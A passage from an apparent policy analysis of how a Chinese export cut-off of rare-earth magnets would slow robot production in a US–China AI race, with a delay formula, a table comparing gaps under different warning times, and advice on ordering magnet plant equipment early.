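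The model does not include minerals, supply chains or trade in goods, and it treats hardware as a single quantity that covers chips, data centres and energy. A Chinese cut-off would resemble the part of full-stack denial that tightens hardware limits and slows reinvestment. Unlike the full package, it would not directly slow AI research, so the success rates for denial are probably too high for minerals alone. The cut-off might affect robots more, but the model does not treat them separately.

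### Who leads, who has the magnets and how much warning there is

Warning matters because a country can start building plants before it loses its supply. The delay it then faces is:

remaining delay = time to build − warning − months of stock

The result cannot fall below zero. The next table assumes yearly doubling, three months of stocks, and no robot production from when the stocks run out until new plants open. It also assumes that a country leading in AI can build magnet plants in 21 months and a country that is behind in four years. The factors are upper limits, because some magnets would still arrive from plants outside China and designers would learn to use fewer.

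| AI leader | Who makes enough magnets | Gap with no warning | Gap with three years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies | Only China | 2.8 times | None |
| China | Only China | 13 times | 1.7 times |
| Either | Both | None from a cut-off | None from a cut-off |

A cut-off would do the most damage if China led in AI and still controlled the magnets. The United States and its allies would have weaker AI to help them build plants and design new motors, while China's robot production kept growing. They could retaliate by withholding chipmaking tools, but this would hurt China less if its AI had already helped it replace those tools. Their best protection would be to have started building plants years earlier.

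If the United States led in AI but China controlled the magnets, a cut-off would hinder American robot production more than AI progress, because software research can continue on existing chips while robots need new motors. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a later feedback loop in which robots build chip factories and mine the materials for them, and a magnet shortage could slow that loop. A country could therefore reach AGI first without becoming the dominant industrial power, a possibility discussed in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*

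China would then face a difficult choice about timing. RAND's model suggests that a follower should act early, before the leader's advantage grows. But an early mineral cut-off also warns the leader to build plants while growth is still slow. If China acted three years before robots began to double every year, American plants could be ready in time. Cutting off minerals just as fast growth began would hurt the United States more, but Beijing would have to recognise that moment and risk the United States already having stocks and new designs.

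If both sides had enough magnets, China's larger number of factories could still give it an advantage, but refusing to export minerals would add little to that advantage. But a magnet supply that met the needs of today's robot makers would soon be too small. If demand doubled every year, a country that produced twice the magnets it needed would have one year before it ran short again.

Governments are unlikely to get a clear signal before fast growth begins. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly companies adopt AI, how much they invest in hardware and how much AI improves through use, and preparing measures in advance. For magnets, the most useful preparation would be to order furnaces, presses and separation tanks early, because missing machines would take time to arrive even with AI's help. If the equipment turns out not to be needed, a government can cancel the order or leave the finished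 plant idle.
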